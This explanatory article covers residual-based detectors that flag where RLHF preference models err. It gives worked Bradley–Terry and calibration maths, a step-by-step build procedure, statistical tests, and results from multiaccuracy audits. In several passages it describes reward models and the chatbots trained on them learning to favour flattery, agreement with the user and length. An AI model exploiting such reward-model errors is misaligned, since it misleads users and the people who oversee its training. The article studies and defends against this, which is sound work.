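# Residual-based detectors for preference model errors

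## What is a residual-based detector, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A residual-based detector is a classifier that flags cases where a preference model is likely to be wrong. A preference model is a machine-learning model that predicts which of two AI responses people would prefer. Developers use these predictions to train chatbots because human judges cannot read everything a chatbot writes during training. As a result, the chatbot can learn the preference model's mistakes. To build a detector, a developer has people judge a small sample of comparisons more carefully than usual, subtracts their judgements from the preference model's predictions, and trains a second model to recognise where the differences (the residuals) are large.

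Gaikwad (2025) proposed residual-based detectors in a working paper, *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment*, for use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI system on people's preferences. The paper describes the method in one sentence.

### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

An annotator sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. The *context*, written x, is the prompt and any other background information, but not the responses.

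The usual way to turn a pile of such choices into a predictor is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it, every item in a comparison has a hidden strength, and people's choices reflect those strengths with some noise. If response A has the score a, response B has the score b, and strength is e raised to the score, then

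P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a−b)).

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. Then e² is 7.39, e¹ is 2.72, and the predicted chance that an annotator picks A is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, because the prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the model. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. In this example, it is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B.

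When developers use the scores to train another model, they call the preference model a *reward model* and the model being trained the *policy*. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) defines the goal of this second step as maximizing the policy's average score minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy. Under the best policy, the probability of each response is exactly its starting probability multiplied by e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The number β sets the weight of the penalty.

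If the starting policy gives the same two responses, A and B, equally often, the trained policy gives A 73% of the time with β at 1. With β at 0.25, the odds become e⁴, about 55 to 1, and it gives A 98% of the time. A one-point lead that represented a 73–27 split among judges has become a near certainty. This is much less acceptable if A scored higher because it was longer rather than because it was better.

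### What an average hides

Developers commonly check a preference model by its accuracy on comparisons held out from training. In an invented example, 500 of 10,000 test comparisons come from prompts in which the user states a mistaken belief. The model picks the better response 30% of the time on those 500, where it tends to prefer answers that agree with the user, and 80% of the time elsewhere. Its overall accuracy is (9,500 × 0.8 + 500 × 0.3) / 10,000 = 77.5%. That is only 2.5 percentage points below its accuracy on the other comparisons, so the drop is unlikely to worry developers.

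Even that small dip depends on good test labels. If the test annotators like flattery as much as the training annotators did, the model may well agree with them 80% of the time on the 500 prompts too, and the reported accuracy stays at 80%.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, an October 2026 paper on the prose style of research articles, reports that raters and reward models are known to favour responses that match the user's views, as well as lists, bold text, links and emojis. Researchers have studied length bias the most, and have built corrections for it into both the training objective and the reward model. Still, the paper cites Singhal and colleagues (2024) in attributing much of the measured gain from preference training to longer answers, and it says researchers find and fix such features one at a time.

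*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured several of these biases by altering responses and comparing how often reward models and people preferred the altered version. For structure, jargon and length, it used 100 single-sentence English questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of two models. By the paper's measure of miscalibration, reward models departed from human preferences by more than 50% on vague and on jargon-heavy responses, and by about 15% on structured ones, with substantial gaps for length and sycophancy as well. Because the sample is narrow, the ranking of the biases is less certain than their existence. OpenAI researchers were still describing the problem in March 2026, when Sodhi, Li and colleagues wrote in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* that models trained on millions of human judgements can absorb quirks of labelling and biases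 such as sycophancy.

Optimisation makes these problems worse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits a reward into a true part and a spurious part, and constructs a small example in which the reward looks predictive before training, but training on it lowers the rate of acceptable answers. Online training adds a feedback loop, because the policy also generates the comparisons that are judged next. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this loop can magnify the differences between the available judges and ideal ones.

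Fixing named biases has a further weakness. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show that correcting for one feature, such as length, can shift the pressure onto a correlated feature. They also prove that a successful fix, a shifted bias and an overcorrection can all get the same result on any score computed from audit data, even when the true reward is known, because the trained policy produces a different mix of responses from the one in the audit data. A detector trained on an audit sample has the same limit. Unlike a list of known biases, though, it doesn't require anyone to guess the bias beforehand, provided the errors cluster in a recognisable way.

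### Residuals, and a classifier to find them

An *audit label* is a preference judgement made with more care than the training labels, on a comparison held out from training. The extra care might mean more time, better-qualified judges or a check of the facts. If p is the probability the model assigns to the response it prefers, so that p is at least one half, then the *residual* is p − 1 when the audit label agrees with the model and p when it does not.

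For the pair above, p is 0.73, so agreement gives a residual of −0.27 and disagreement gives +0.73. Let q be the share of audit labels that would agree with the model in a very large sample. If q is also 0.73, the residuals average 0.73 × (−0.27) + 0.27 × 0.73 = 0. If q is only 0.40, they average 0.40 × (−0.27) + 0.60 × 0.73 = 0.33, which equals p − q. The average residual therefore measures how overconfident the model is, and a negative average means it is underconfident.

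An auditor can learn almost nothing from a single residual. When a perfectly calibrated model gives a response a 27% chance of being preferred, the residual will still be +0.73 on 27% of such pairs, because people differ and labels are noisy. The auditor has to check whether large residuals cluster in similar contexts, so the method needs a classifier as well as a list of the largest residuals.

The detector also needs the audit labels. Simple calculus shows why the training labels are not enough, although none of the papers above explains it in these terms. The training penalty is −ln p when the annotator agreed with the model and −ln(1−p) when the annotator did not. The slopes of those penalties with respect to the difference in scores are p − 1 and p, which are the residuals on the training labels. Training pushes the model toward the point where these slopes cancel out. A flexible model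 that has learned its annotators' taste for flattery will therefore show no pattern in its residuals when its developers compare it with those annotators.

Statisticians looked for structure in residuals long before language models existed. After fitting a line to data, they routinely plot the residuals against each input. If the residuals curve or cluster in one region, the line does not capture some pattern in the data, whatever its average error. Later work on fairness in machine learning automated the search for groups on which a predictor errs, an approach called *multiaccuracy*.

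People also still do this kind of analysis by reading examples. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) selected up to 200 items from each of sixteen tasks where a full preference model gave the true label a much higher probability than a model limited to stated criteria did. Two language models drafted descriptions of what those items had in common, two human annotators read the items alongside matched ones, and the team turned 89 descriptions into measurements. Because the gap is between two models, the exercise is related to residual analysis but not an example of it. It did reveal a problem that applies to both. The same property tended to make the limited model underrate the preferred texts and overrate the rejected ones, so pooling the two groups would have made the effects cancel.

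An *x-only* detector takes only the context as input, while other designs also take the responses. For an x-only detector, p and q have to be averages over the pairs of responses that occur in a context. Such a detector is better suited to a bias towards agreeing with the user, whose opinion is in the prompt, than to a bias towards length, which is a property of the responses.

Two rates describe how well a detector works. The *true positive rate*, τ, is the share of contexts in the target set that it flags. The *false positive rate*, φ, is the share of contexts outside the target set that it flags. Even when τ is high and φ is low, most of the flags can be wrong. If 500 of 10,000 contexts belong to the target set, and τ is 80% and φ is 10%, the detector flags 400 contexts that it should and 950 that it should not. Its *precision*, the share of flags that are right, is 400 / 1,350, or about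 30%.

### What Gaikwad proposed

Gaikwad considers the possibility that human feedback is wrong in a consistent way in some contexts and sound in the rest. The contexts with biased feedback form the *hard set*, and α is the share of all contexts in it. A learner that was told which contexts these are could focus its questions on them and, by the paper's theorems, would need far fewer labels. Gaikwad calls an ideal source of this information a *calibration oracle*. Its only input is the context, and it flags every context in the hard set (τ = 1) and no others (φ = 0).

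No such oracle exists, so the paper ends by calling for x-only detectors that approximate one. It lists three kinds: the residual-based detector, one that flags disagreement between two preference models, and one that tests the labelling process with extra queries. For the residual-based detector, the only instructions are to measure a trained preference model's residuals on audit data kept out of its training, then use them to build a classifier that can "predict large residual regions". The paper does not specify how large the audit set should be, what counts as a large residual, or what sort of classifier to use.

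Gaikwad sketches a test on artificial data. Contexts are points in 10 or 50 dimensions, drawn from two bell-shaped clusters. The smaller cluster is the hard one and contains 1%, 5% or 10% of the points. Each context has two possible responses, and labels in the hard cluster deviate from an even split by 5 or 10 percentage points. A detector trained on a small audit set then selects which contexts to query, and the experimenter measures how many queries this saves over ten random seeds.

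As written, the sketch makes every context hard, because it defines the hard set as the *support* of the smaller cluster (everywhere a point from it could fall), and a bell curve has no edge. The obvious fix is to call a point hard if it came from the smaller cluster. But τ and φ would then depend on the distance between the clusters, which the protocol doesn't specify, so an experimenter could get nearly any detector they liked by changing that distance. If the centres are two standard deviations apart, a cut halfway between them gives a τ of 84% and a φ of 16%. At four standard deviations, the figures are 98% and 2%. These figures come from the normal curve, not from the paper.

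The paper also doesn't report a result. Its three versions are dated 4, 10 and 15 September 2025. In the third, the "Empirical Indications" section describes three figures but has placeholders where they should be. An earlier draft reported small experiments on remedies such as richer supervision, better-calibrated annotators, adversarial data and a tighter limit on optimisation, but not on a detector. In a note on the listing, Gaikwad invites others to collaborate on large-scale experiments. No later version, test of the detector or published reply has turned up, so nobody seems to have taken up the invitation in print.

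### The hard set and the model-error set

The idea itself also has a gap that the paper does not address. The calibration oracle identifies contexts where the *feedback* is biased, whereas residuals identify contexts where the *model* differs from the audit labels. The *model-error set* is the set of contexts on which p and q differ by more than some stated amount, say 0.2. It can overlap a lot with the set of biased-feedback contexts, or hardly at all.

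If annotators rewarded flattery on the prompts that contain a mistaken belief, the model learned to do the same, and the auditors checked the facts, then those prompts belong to both sets and the detector has an error to find. But if such prompts were so rare in training that the model fell back on what it had learned elsewhere and got them right, they are still in the hard set but don't show up in the residuals. The detector also finds nothing if the auditors like flattery too, because p and q then agree even though both are wrong.

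Residuals can also expose errors when the feedback is unbiased. Suppose the annotators judged questions about tax law impeccably, but there were only a dozen such questions, and the model is confidently guessing. Residuals will expose the guessing, and more ordinary labels would fix it. If the annotators reward flattery, however, collecting more labels from them would only entrench the problem.

Gaikwad writes that each kind of detector yields estimates of τ and φ that can be used directly in the theorem about how many labels the detector saves. The theorem requires these rates for the hard set, but an audit of residuals gives them for the model-error set. Suppose that of 10,000 contexts, 500 are in the hard set, 600 are in the model-error set, and 300 are in both. A detector that flags exactly the 600 identifies the model's errors perfectly, but for the hard set its τ is 300/500, or 60%,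 and its φ is 300/9,500, or about 3%.

An auditor could find out how far the sets diverge by also collecting ordinary labels on the audited comparisons and comparing the two kinds of label directly, without using the model. Gaikwad suggests such a comparison to estimate how strong the bias is, but only on contexts the detector has flagged, which would exclude the 200 hard contexts it missed.

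## How is one built, step by step?

Gaikwad's one sentence leaves most of the building to the reader. The closest published recipe comes from medicine. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Is this model reliable for everyone?*, audited models that predict a patient's risk. They wanted to know whether any group of patients has a true rate more than a tolerance δ away from the predicted one, and such a group is the model-error set under another name. Adapted to preferences, the procedure runs as follows:

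1. Train the preference model on the ordinary comparisons, then freeze it.
2. Draw a random sample of contexts that the model never saw in training, from the same stream of prompts on which the detector will run. Generate two responses to each with the chatbot whose answers the preference model scores.
3. Collect an audit label for each pair. Show the judges the two responses in random order, and hide the model's choice from them.
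4. Compute p and the residual for each pair.
5. Group near-duplicate prompts, and deal whole groups into a fitting part, a threshold part and a test part.
6. On the fitting part, train a model to predict the residual from the context.
7. On the threshold part, choose the cutoff above which the detector flags a context.
8. On the test part, test the finished detector, once.

### Splitting the audit labels

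Step 5 assigns prompts to the fitting and test parts in groups because prompts are often related. Suppose 30 of 600 audited prompts reword one tax question that the preference model gets wrong. If 20 of them land in the fitting part and 10 in the test part, a classifier that has memorised the question will flag all 10 and appear to have found ten errors, when it has found only one. Several response pairs from the same prompt, or several turns of one conversation, cause the same problem.

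How much data to put in each part depends on the purpose. Feng and colleagues prove a lower bound on the chance of detecting a badly calibrated group, and in that bound extra test data help much more than extra fitting data. They recommend fitting on just enough data to get a usable model of the residuals and testing on the rest. This suits an auditor who only wants to know whether the model has a problem somewhere. A developer who plans to use the detector afterwards should use more data for fitting, because a detector can beat chance and still be too crude to use. *Significance tests of feature relevance for a black-box learner* (2021) uses a large fitting set and a small test set, and lists this as a limitation because it is conservative. As a rule of thumb, a sensible start is half the labels for fitting and a quarter for each of the other parts.

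Cross-validation wastes fewer labels than a single split. The auditor divides the data into, say, five folds, fits the residual model five times with a different fold left out each time, and scores each fold with the model that never saw it. Feng and colleagues extend their test to this design, assuming that the fitted models become stable as the data grow. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026), which tests classifiers for fit instead of accuracy, uses a single split and leaves a cross-validated version to future work.

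### The choice of residual decides what the detector finds

The detector could learn to predict the square of the residual, its absolute size or its signed value. Squaring looks natural because it counts errors in both directions. But the residual is p − 1 with probability q and p otherwise, so its expected square is

q(1−p)² + (1−q)p² = q(1−q) + (p−q)².

The first term on the right is the variance of the labels, which depends on how evenly judges split and would be there even if the model were perfect. Only the second term is model error. Three invented contexts show how combining the two terms affects a ranking.

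| Context | p | q | q(1−q) | (p−q)² | Mean square | Mean absolute | Mean signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested question | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Close call | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Clear favourite | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.0225 | 0.1825 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

The model is overconfident by 15 percentage points on the clear favourite and exactly right on the contested question, yet the contested question has the larger mean squared residual. Absolute residuals do even worse, because they rank the contested question highest. Only the signed residual ranks the contexts by how wrong the model is.

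The example is typical. A gap of 0.2 between p and q raises the mean squared residual by 0.04, whereas moving from an even split among judges to a 90–10 split lowers it by 0.16. A detector trained on squared residuals will therefore mostly learn which questions judges disagree on. Statisticians sometimes want to learn this kind of thing. Shah and Bühlmann (2015), in *Goodness of fit tests for high-dimensional linear models*, trained a model on absolute residuals to find out whether the noise in a dataset varied from case to case.

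Another option is to predict the total error and subtract the noise afterwards. *DEUP* (2021), short for direct epistemic uncertainty prediction, trains one model to predict the loss on new data, estimates the irreducible noise separately, and subtracts it from the predicted loss. When the noise can't be estimated, it uses the total loss as a pessimistic estimate of epistemic uncertainty. For preferences, this would mean flagging contested questions again.

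Having a second judge label each pair solves that problem but doubles the labelling cost. Two independent judges disagree on a fraction 2q(1−q) of pairs, so the noise to subtract is half their disagreement rate. The auditor can instead multiply the two residuals, because their product averages (p−q)² with no noise term. For the clear favourite, both judges agree with the model 64% of the time (a product of 0.0025), they split 32% of the time (−0.0475), and both disagree with it 4% of the time (0.9025). The average is 0.0016 − 0.0152 + 0.0361 = 0.0225, which equals (p−q)². If the judges share a bias, they aren't independent and the average product will no longer equal (p−q)².

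### Which way round to subtract

The most obvious sign convention for a signed residual is wrong for an x-only detector. Preference data often record whether the *first* response won, so an auditor might take the model's probability that the first response wins and subtract 1 if the judge picked it and 0 otherwise.

In the close call, p = 0.8 and q = 0.6. When the model's preferred response comes first, the residual averages 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2. When it comes second, the model gives the first response a probability of 0.2, judges pick that response 40% of the time, and the residual averages 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. If the order is random, each case occurs half the time, so the mean residual is zero. The residuals cancel this way for every p and q, so a regression on the context alone would have no signal to fit, however bad the model is.

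The residual defined here avoids this because it is always measured from the model's preferred response. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018) do something similar in *Multiaccuracy*. They search for errors separately among the cases a classifier scores above one half and those it scores below, because false positives and false negatives may have different causes.

Measuring residuals from the model's choice can still hide a bias. Suppose the preference model scores every flattering response one point too high. In one pair, judges favour the flattering response by one point, so under the Bradley–Terry model 73% of them pick it, but the preference model predicts 88%. In another pair, judges favour the honest response by two points, so 88% pick it, but the preference model predicts 73%. The preference model chooses the right response both times, but it is overconfident by 15 percentage points in the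 first pair and underconfident by 15 in the second. If both pairs are equally common in a context, the average residual is zero.

The auditor could instead calculate each residual for the flattering response. The model's probability is then 15 points too high in both pairs (88% against 73%, and 27% against 12%), which makes the bias visible. But somebody has to suspect flattery first, and the method was attractive because it didn't require guessing the bias. The worst errors, where the bias is strong enough to flip the model's choice, cannot cancel one another in this way. In those pairs p is at least one half and q is below it, so the residual is positive on average. Underconfidence on other pairs in the same context can still dilute these errors.

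### Regression or classification

Read literally, Gaikwad's instruction is to label each audited pair's residual as large or not and train a classifier on the labels. Since p is at least 0.5, a residual exceeds 0.5 just when the judge disagreed with the model (leaving aside exact ties). With 0.5 as the cutoff, the classifier therefore learns 1 − q, the rate at which judges disagree with the model. In the table, that rate is 50% for the contested question, 40% for the close call and 20% for the clear favourite, so the contested question again scores highest, although it is the only context without model error.

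Raising the threshold to 0.75 excludes the contested question, because a prediction of 50% can't produce a residual that large. But a calibrated context with p = q = 0.8 still produces large residuals 20% of the time, exactly as often as the clear favourite, where the model predicts 95%. The marks don't record the difference between 0.8 and 0.95, which is the only difference between the calibrated forecast and the overconfident one.

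Regression on the signed residual keeps that difference. Its output estimates p − q in probability units, so the developer can compare it directly with the tolerance. The auditors in *Multiaccuracy* were such regressions. A classifier can also keep the difference if it starts from the model's own forecast. Feng and colleagues write the log-odds of the outcome as the model's predicted log-odds (shifted by the tolerance) plus a correction that depends on the case. When the correction is near zero, the slope of the likelihood is the residual multiplied by the detector's output, so the two approaches are closely related.

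Plain classification is reasonable when the audit labels establish which answer is correct. If the judges check facts and one answer is false, q is 0 or 1 for each pair, so the answer that loses the vote is wrong and there is no honest disagreement to confuse with error. Plain classification is the weaker choice for matters of taste, where judges can honestly disagree.

A regression still needs a cutoff before it can flag anything. Gaikwad notes that among all rules that flag the same share of contexts, a cutoff on a score catches the most hard contexts, provided that a higher score always means higher odds of being hard. To find the cutoff, an auditor can use a chart from Feng and colleagues, who sort the cases from the highest predicted residual down and keep a running total of the actual residuals beyond the tolerance, weighted by the predictions. The total climbs while the model's errors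 exceed the tolerance, then flattens or falls, so the peak indicates the size of the badly calibrated group.

This simplified example leaves out the weights and uses invented numbers, with a tolerance of 0.1. The top 20 contexts have an average residual of 0.30, the next 20 have 0.15, and the next 20 have 0.05. For each group, the developer subtracts the tolerance from the average residual, multiplies by 20, and adds the result to a running total. The total is 20 × 0.20 = 4 after the top 20, 4 + 20 × 0.05 = 5 after 40, and 5 − 20 × 0.05 = 4 after 60. It is highest after 40, so the developer would flag contexts that score at least as high as those in the top 40. If the developer only has the budget to re-label 5% of prompts, that limit sets the cutoff instead.

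### What the detector takes as input

An x-only detector can run before the chatbot has written anything, so it can be used to decide which prompts to send to annotators, as Gaikwad intends. The theorem about saved labels covers only detectors of this type. Their drawback is that they average over response pairs, which can hide large errors. Suppose the preference model is overconfident by 0.3 on the 20% of pairs where one response is much longer than the other, and calibrated on the rest. The average for the context is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. With a tolerance of 0.2, the context isn't in the model-error set, although the model is badly wrong on one pair in five.

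A detector that also takes the responses as input could find those pairs. It must give the same output when the two responses are swapped, which a developer can ensure by feeding it differences, such as the length of the preferred response minus the length of the rejected one. It can also take p as an input, so it can learn that the model is overconfident mainly when its predictions are nearly certain. But it can only run once both responses exist, and its extra inputs give it more ways to fit noise.

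The auditor can test whether including the responses improves the detector's predictions. *Significance tests of feature relevance* describes tests of whether a group of features improves a black-box predictor, though they lose power because they split the data. For logistic regression, Janková, Shah and colleagues (2019) offer another test in *Goodness-of-fit testing in high-dimensional generalized linear models*. The auditor fits the model without the group, then checks whether any feature in the group correlates with the residuals.

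The context can be represented by a short list of properties (topic, language, whether the user states an opinion) or by an *embedding*, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a neural network uses to represent a text. The preference model's own internal embedding is the most convenient, but it may be a poor choice. When Kim and colleagues audited a network that classified faces by gender, they found errors more effectively with an embedding from a separately trained network than with the classifier's internal representation. A plausible explanation is that a network discards information it doesn't use, and that information may be what distinguishes the cases it gets wrong. This was one experiment on images, so it is only a reason to try both kinds of embedding.

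Feng and colleagues report that the choice of fitting method has a similar effect. Random forests, which average many decision trees, were poor at extracting the signal missed by a risk model that was also made of trees. The team advises auditors to try several kinds of residual model.

### Learning from a few hundred labels

Individual residuals are very noisy. On the close call, the average residual is 0.2, but a single residual has a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.49. To put the average two standard errors above zero, an auditor needs (2 × 0.49 / 0.2)² = 24 labels from such contexts. If these contexts make up 5% of prompts, a random audit has to include about 24 / 0.05 = 480 prompts. This assumes that the auditor already knows which prompts belong together, which the detector has to work out from the same labels.

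Searching for the group creates false discoveries. Suppose the preference model is perfectly calibrated, with p = q = 0.8 everywhere, and the auditor has 300 labels and 50 unrelated yes-or-no features, each true of 60 prompts. The average residual among 60 prompts has a standard error of 0.4 / √60 = 0.052. The largest of 50 independent draws from a normal curve lies about 2.25 standard errors above the mean, so the feature with the largest average residual will falsely show overconfidence of about 12 points.

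The danger is greater with an embedding, because a linear regression can generally reproduce every residual exactly, noise included, once the features outnumber the labels. *Regularisation* limits this by penalising large weights. Ridge regression penalises their squares, which shrinks them all, while the Lasso penalises their absolute sizes and sets many to exactly zero. With a few hundred labels, a heavily penalised linear model on a few dozen features is a better first attempt than a fine-tuned language model. Kim and colleagues warn that their auditors will also start to fit noise if they can learn rich enough patterns.

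The builder still has to choose the strength of the penalty. This is usually done by cross-validation within the fitting part, but Feng and colleagues caution that on small audits it tends to overfit and pick a poor detector. They instead keep a pool of candidates and test them together, correcting for the number tried. The correction requires little extra signal, because the amount needed to overcome the noise grows only with the square root of a logarithm. By their formula, with 200 test labels and a 5% false-alarm rate, going from one candidate to twenty raises that amount by a factor of √(ln 80,400 / ln 4,020) = 1.17.

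A few hundred labels may be enough to show whether the model is badly calibrated for some group, but not which one. For this reason, Feng and colleagues chose the easier question of whether such a group exists. They write that methods for identifying or repairing these groups are either exploratory or have guarantees that typically require at least tens or hundreds of thousands of observations.

### Are the residuals predictable at all?

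Before relying on a detector, its builder should check that it predicts residuals better than chance. The usual calibration check can't replace this step, because it groups cases by predicted probability and compares only each group's average prediction with its average outcome. If the model predicts 80% for two equally common kinds of prompt whose true rates are 70% and 90%, the average outcome is 80% and the model passes. Janková and colleagues describe this weakness in the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, a standard calibration check for logistic regression.

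Shah and Bühlmann introduced *residual prediction tests* to use any machine-learning method as the check. They fit a linear model, train a second model to predict its residuals, and record the prediction error. Then they simulate many sets of residuals as they would look if the linear model were correct, and run the same second model on each. If B is the number of simulations, the p-value is

(1 + the number of simulated sets with an error as low as the real one) / (B + 1).

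If the second model fits the real residuals better than it fits any of 249 simulated sets, the p-value is 1/250, or 0.4%. The second model can be of any complexity, because it overfits the simulated residuals as much as the real ones.

Shah and Bühlmann's example uses records of 442 diabetes patients, with ten measurements each and a score for how far the disease had progressed a year later. They tested whether a linear model missed any curved effects or interactions. An F-test, which fits all the extra terms without a penalty, gave a p-value of about 10%, because noise in the unpenalised fit hid the signal in the residuals. They instead used the Lasso with 100 penalty strengths. At each strength they measured how many standard deviations the real error lay below the simulated ones, and took the largest value. They did the same for every simulated set, so the p-value, which was under 1%,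 accounts for the search over penalty strengths.

Janková and colleagues extended the idea to logistic regression, the method behind Bradley–Terry, which handles yes-or-no outcomes such as preferences. They fit the model separately on two halves of the data and train a random forest on the residuals from one half. They apply the forest to the other half, remove the part of its predictions that the original model could have captured, and correlate the rest with the residuals from that half. If the original model is correct, the result follows a standard normal distribution.

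One simulation with 500 variables and 800 observations left a nonlinear effect out of the model and varied its strength. With no effect missing, the test raised a false alarm in 2–6% of runs, close to the intended 5%. It detected the weakest effect in 12–18% of runs, an effect twice as strong in 52–86%, and one three times as strong in 94–96%. A version given the five relevant variables in advance detected the weakest effect in 18–52% of runs. Although each figure for the main test comes from only 50 runs, the results show that a test using 800 labels can easily miss a mild error when it has to search many variables.

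Their guarantee applies to logistic regressions, but a preference model is a large neural network. Feng and colleagues avoid this limitation by taking the frozen model's probabilities as given. To test whether a preference model is calibrated, an auditor would draw artificial labels from these probabilities, score the detectors on them, and repeat. The auditor would conclude that the model is miscalibrated if the score on the real labels beat 95% of the artificial scores. Feng and colleagues' approach had more than twice the power of earlier tests on a model that predicts deaths.

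The calculation is simple for a single detector whose cutoff is already fixed. Suppose the detector flags 40 contexts in the test part, the preference model is 80% confident on each, and judges disagree with it 16 times. If the model were calibrated, judges would disagree 8 times on average, and the binomial probability of 16 or more disagreements would be 0.3%. If the developer tolerates errors of up to 0.1, the comparison is with a 70% agreement rate, which gives 12 expected disagreements and about a 12% chance of 16 or more. The same data are therefore strong evidence that the model is overconfident on those contexts, but weak evidence that it is overconfident by more than 10 percentage points.

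A preference model may be overconfident everywhere, in which case its residuals fail the test even though there is no particular region to find. *SPARK* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2026) therefore subtracts the average from the function it compares with the residuals, so that a uniform shift drops out. The paper also shows that a test built on one such function can miss a large error whose pattern is uncorrelated with that function. Its own test instead multiplies the residuals of every pair of cases, gives more weight to pairs with similar inputs, and adds up the products. The sum is large when similar cases have errors of the same sign.

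Running residuals through such a test will not produce a detector. *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (2016) argues that Shah and Bühlmann's test detects poor fit in general but doesn't show where it lies, and that decision trees, an obvious way to find it, can split the group of interest between branches. If the test is significant, a developer still has to check that the flagged contexts are the bad ones. If it is not significant after a few hundred labels, simulations by Janková and colleagues suggest that it could easily have missed a mild error.

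## Where has a model trained to predict another model's errors been tested, and did it work?

Gaikwad's detector remains untested, but researchers have trained models to predict the mistakes of face classifiers, income predictors, AI judges and a reward model for robots. The predictions were usually good enough to improve the original model or the decisions that depended on it. But in most of these studies, researchers corrected the model's outputs without flagging individual cases. Only the robotics study reports enough counts to calculate a true and a false positive rate.

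### Correcting a model from its residuals

The oldest of these tests dates from 2018, when Kim and colleagues set out to make classifiers *multiaccurate*, a property that Hébert-Johnson and co-authors had proposed the same year. Take a model f that gives each case x a probability that its label y is 1. The model is multiaccurate if, for every function c in a chosen collection,

the average of c(x) × (f(x) − y) over all cases is at most a set tolerance.

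Each function c in the collection is a test. If c is 1 for people over 60 and 0 for everyone else, it tests whether the predictions for that age group are too high on average, and −c tests whether they are too low. The collection might contain a function for every group that a combination of four features can describe. It can't contain every possible function, because a model would then have to predict every label correctly to pass.

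The average covers the whole population, so the same tolerance allows larger average errors in smaller groups. With a tolerance of 0.01, predictions for a group that makes up 5% of cases can be 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2 too high on average and still pass. An auditor who cares about rare prompts would need a very small tolerance, and therefore many labels.

Kim and colleagues' algorithm, Multiaccuracy Boost, requires only the model's predictions and a fairly small labelled sample. In each round, it fits a simple learner, the auditor, to the residuals f(x) − y on three groups of cases, which are all the cases, those the original model scored above 50%, and those it scored below. It keeps the fit h that correlates best with the residuals and stops if the correlation is within the tolerance. Otherwise, it multiplies the predictions in the group h was fitted on by e^(−ηh(x)), up to rescaling, where η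 is a step size, and audits the corrected model again. If η is 1, the multiplier is 0.82 where the auditor's output is 0.2 and 1.22 where it is −0.2.

In theory each round uses fresh labels. When labels are scarce, Kim and colleagues suggest reusing one batch and adding noise to limit overfitting.

One test of this approach audited a gender classifier trained on more than 200,000 celebrity photos. The classifier was 98.4% accurate on photos from the same collection, but on another collection, LFW+a, it misclassified 23.1% of women and 0.7% of men. On PPB, a small set balanced by gender and skin colour, it misclassified 39.8% of dark-skinned women and no light-skinned men. The auditor was a ridge regression on an embedding of each photo, with no information about race or gender. It was trained to predict the residual divided by f(1−f), where f is the classifier's predicted probability. This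 gives confident mistakes far more weight. For example, a mistake made with 90% confidence counts as 10 instead of 0.9.

In the second case study, the model predicted whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. The third used the health records of 40,000 people, with invented disease labels that followed a different formula for each combination of sex and age group. In both, the auditor was a decision tree that received neither the sensitive features nor any list of groups. It had 3,017 labels for income and 4,000 for disease.

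| Task | Group | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, LFW+a | Women | 23.1% | 11.3% |
| | Men | 0.7% | 3.2% |
| Faces, PPB | Everyone | 9.9% | 3.9% |
| | Dark-skinned women | 39.8% | 12.5% |
| | Men | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| Income | Everyone | 19.3% | 14.7% |
| | Women | 9.3% | 7.2% |
| | Men | 24.2% | 18.3% |
| Invented disease | Everyone | 18.9% | 16.0% |
| | Older women | 36.8% | 26.5% |
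| | Younger men | 12.8% | 11.6% |

The auditors found the groups with the worst errors without anyone naming them, but the correction made the face classifier worse for men on both collections. LFW+a's test set had 6,880 photos, 79% of them of men, so the correction led to about 170 fewer mistakes on women and about 136 more on men. The paper reports that overall error fell from 5.4% to 4.1%, but its group figures imply a smaller drop, to 4.9% (0.21 × 11.3% + 0.79 × 3.2%).

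Kim and colleagues proved that the error in any audited group can rise to at most about three times its original level, plus a margin. They called this bound very pessimistic and did not expect any increase in practice. A detector that only sends flagged cases to human judges avoids this side effect, because no prediction changes until a person has looked at the case.

The disease and income results are clearer because every group improved. When Kim and colleagues instead trained a separate network for each group on the same audit labels, the overall error was 19.7% for income and 19.5% for disease, slightly worse than with no correction. A few thousand labels were therefore enough to learn where an existing model went wrong, but too few to train an equally good replacement. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that poor training of the original models may explain some of the gains.

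On PPB, the auditor had only 855 labels. Retraining the last two layers of the face network on those labels gave an overall error of 2.2%, compared with 3.9% for Multiaccuracy Boost. The gap narrowed as the audit set shrank, and Multiaccuracy Boost did better than retraining when labels were very scarce.

Kim and colleagues found only a small advantage for a separately trained embedding, so the case for avoiding a model's own embedding is weak. On PPB, the error after correction was 3.9% with the separate embedding and 4.3% or 5.1% with the classifier's own internal layers. That is a difference of about two to five mistakes, because the test set had only 415 people. On LFW+a, the reported error was 4.1% with the separate embedding and 4.5% or 4.9% with the internal layers. However, the separate embedding's error rates for each group imply an overall error of 4.9%, and if that figure is correct,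 it had no advantage. It also gave the lowest error for women on LFW+a and the highest for men.

The closest the study comes to flagging is a set of example photos, the PPB test images to which the auditor gave the most extreme scores. In the first round these images were all of women, and in the second they were all of dark-skinned women. This suggests that the scores rank cases sensibly, but the paper doesn't report how many mistakes a given cutoff would catch.

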